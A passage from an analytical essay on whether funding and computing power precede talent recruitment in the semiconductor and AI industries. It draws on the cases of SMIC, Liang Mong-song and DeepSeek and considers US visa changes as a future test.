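In the chip cases, funding mostly came before the engineers moved. China funded its recruitment drive before ASML's veterans moved, and SMIC's major shareholders had already invested in the company when they invited Liang. Personal grievances also mattered, since Liang might never have left TSMC if it had promoted him. But his grievance doesn't explain his choice of employers, which could afford him and had factories where he could use what he knew.

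In AI, too, computing power seems to have come before talent. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before it founded the company, so the chips were already there when the young researchers joined. The order is less clear for China as a whole, because its universities, AI companies and research budgets all grew together, and the conference data cannot separate their effects.

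A wave of recruitment is therefore good evidence that someone has decided to fund an attempt to catch up, but weak evidence that the attempt will succeed. A forecaster can judge its chances by checking whether the recruits cover all the necessary specialties and whether their employer can get the tools they used before. Recruits can still speed up progress a great deal once the employer has everything else it needs, as Liang did at Samsung.

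The American visa changes may eventually provide a better test, because the US government did not make them in response to the state of Chinese AI. If American AI research loses ground in the early 2030s while the country still leads in funding and chips, the loss of researchers will be a likely cause. Computing power probably mattered more if American research holds its position with far fewer foreign students.
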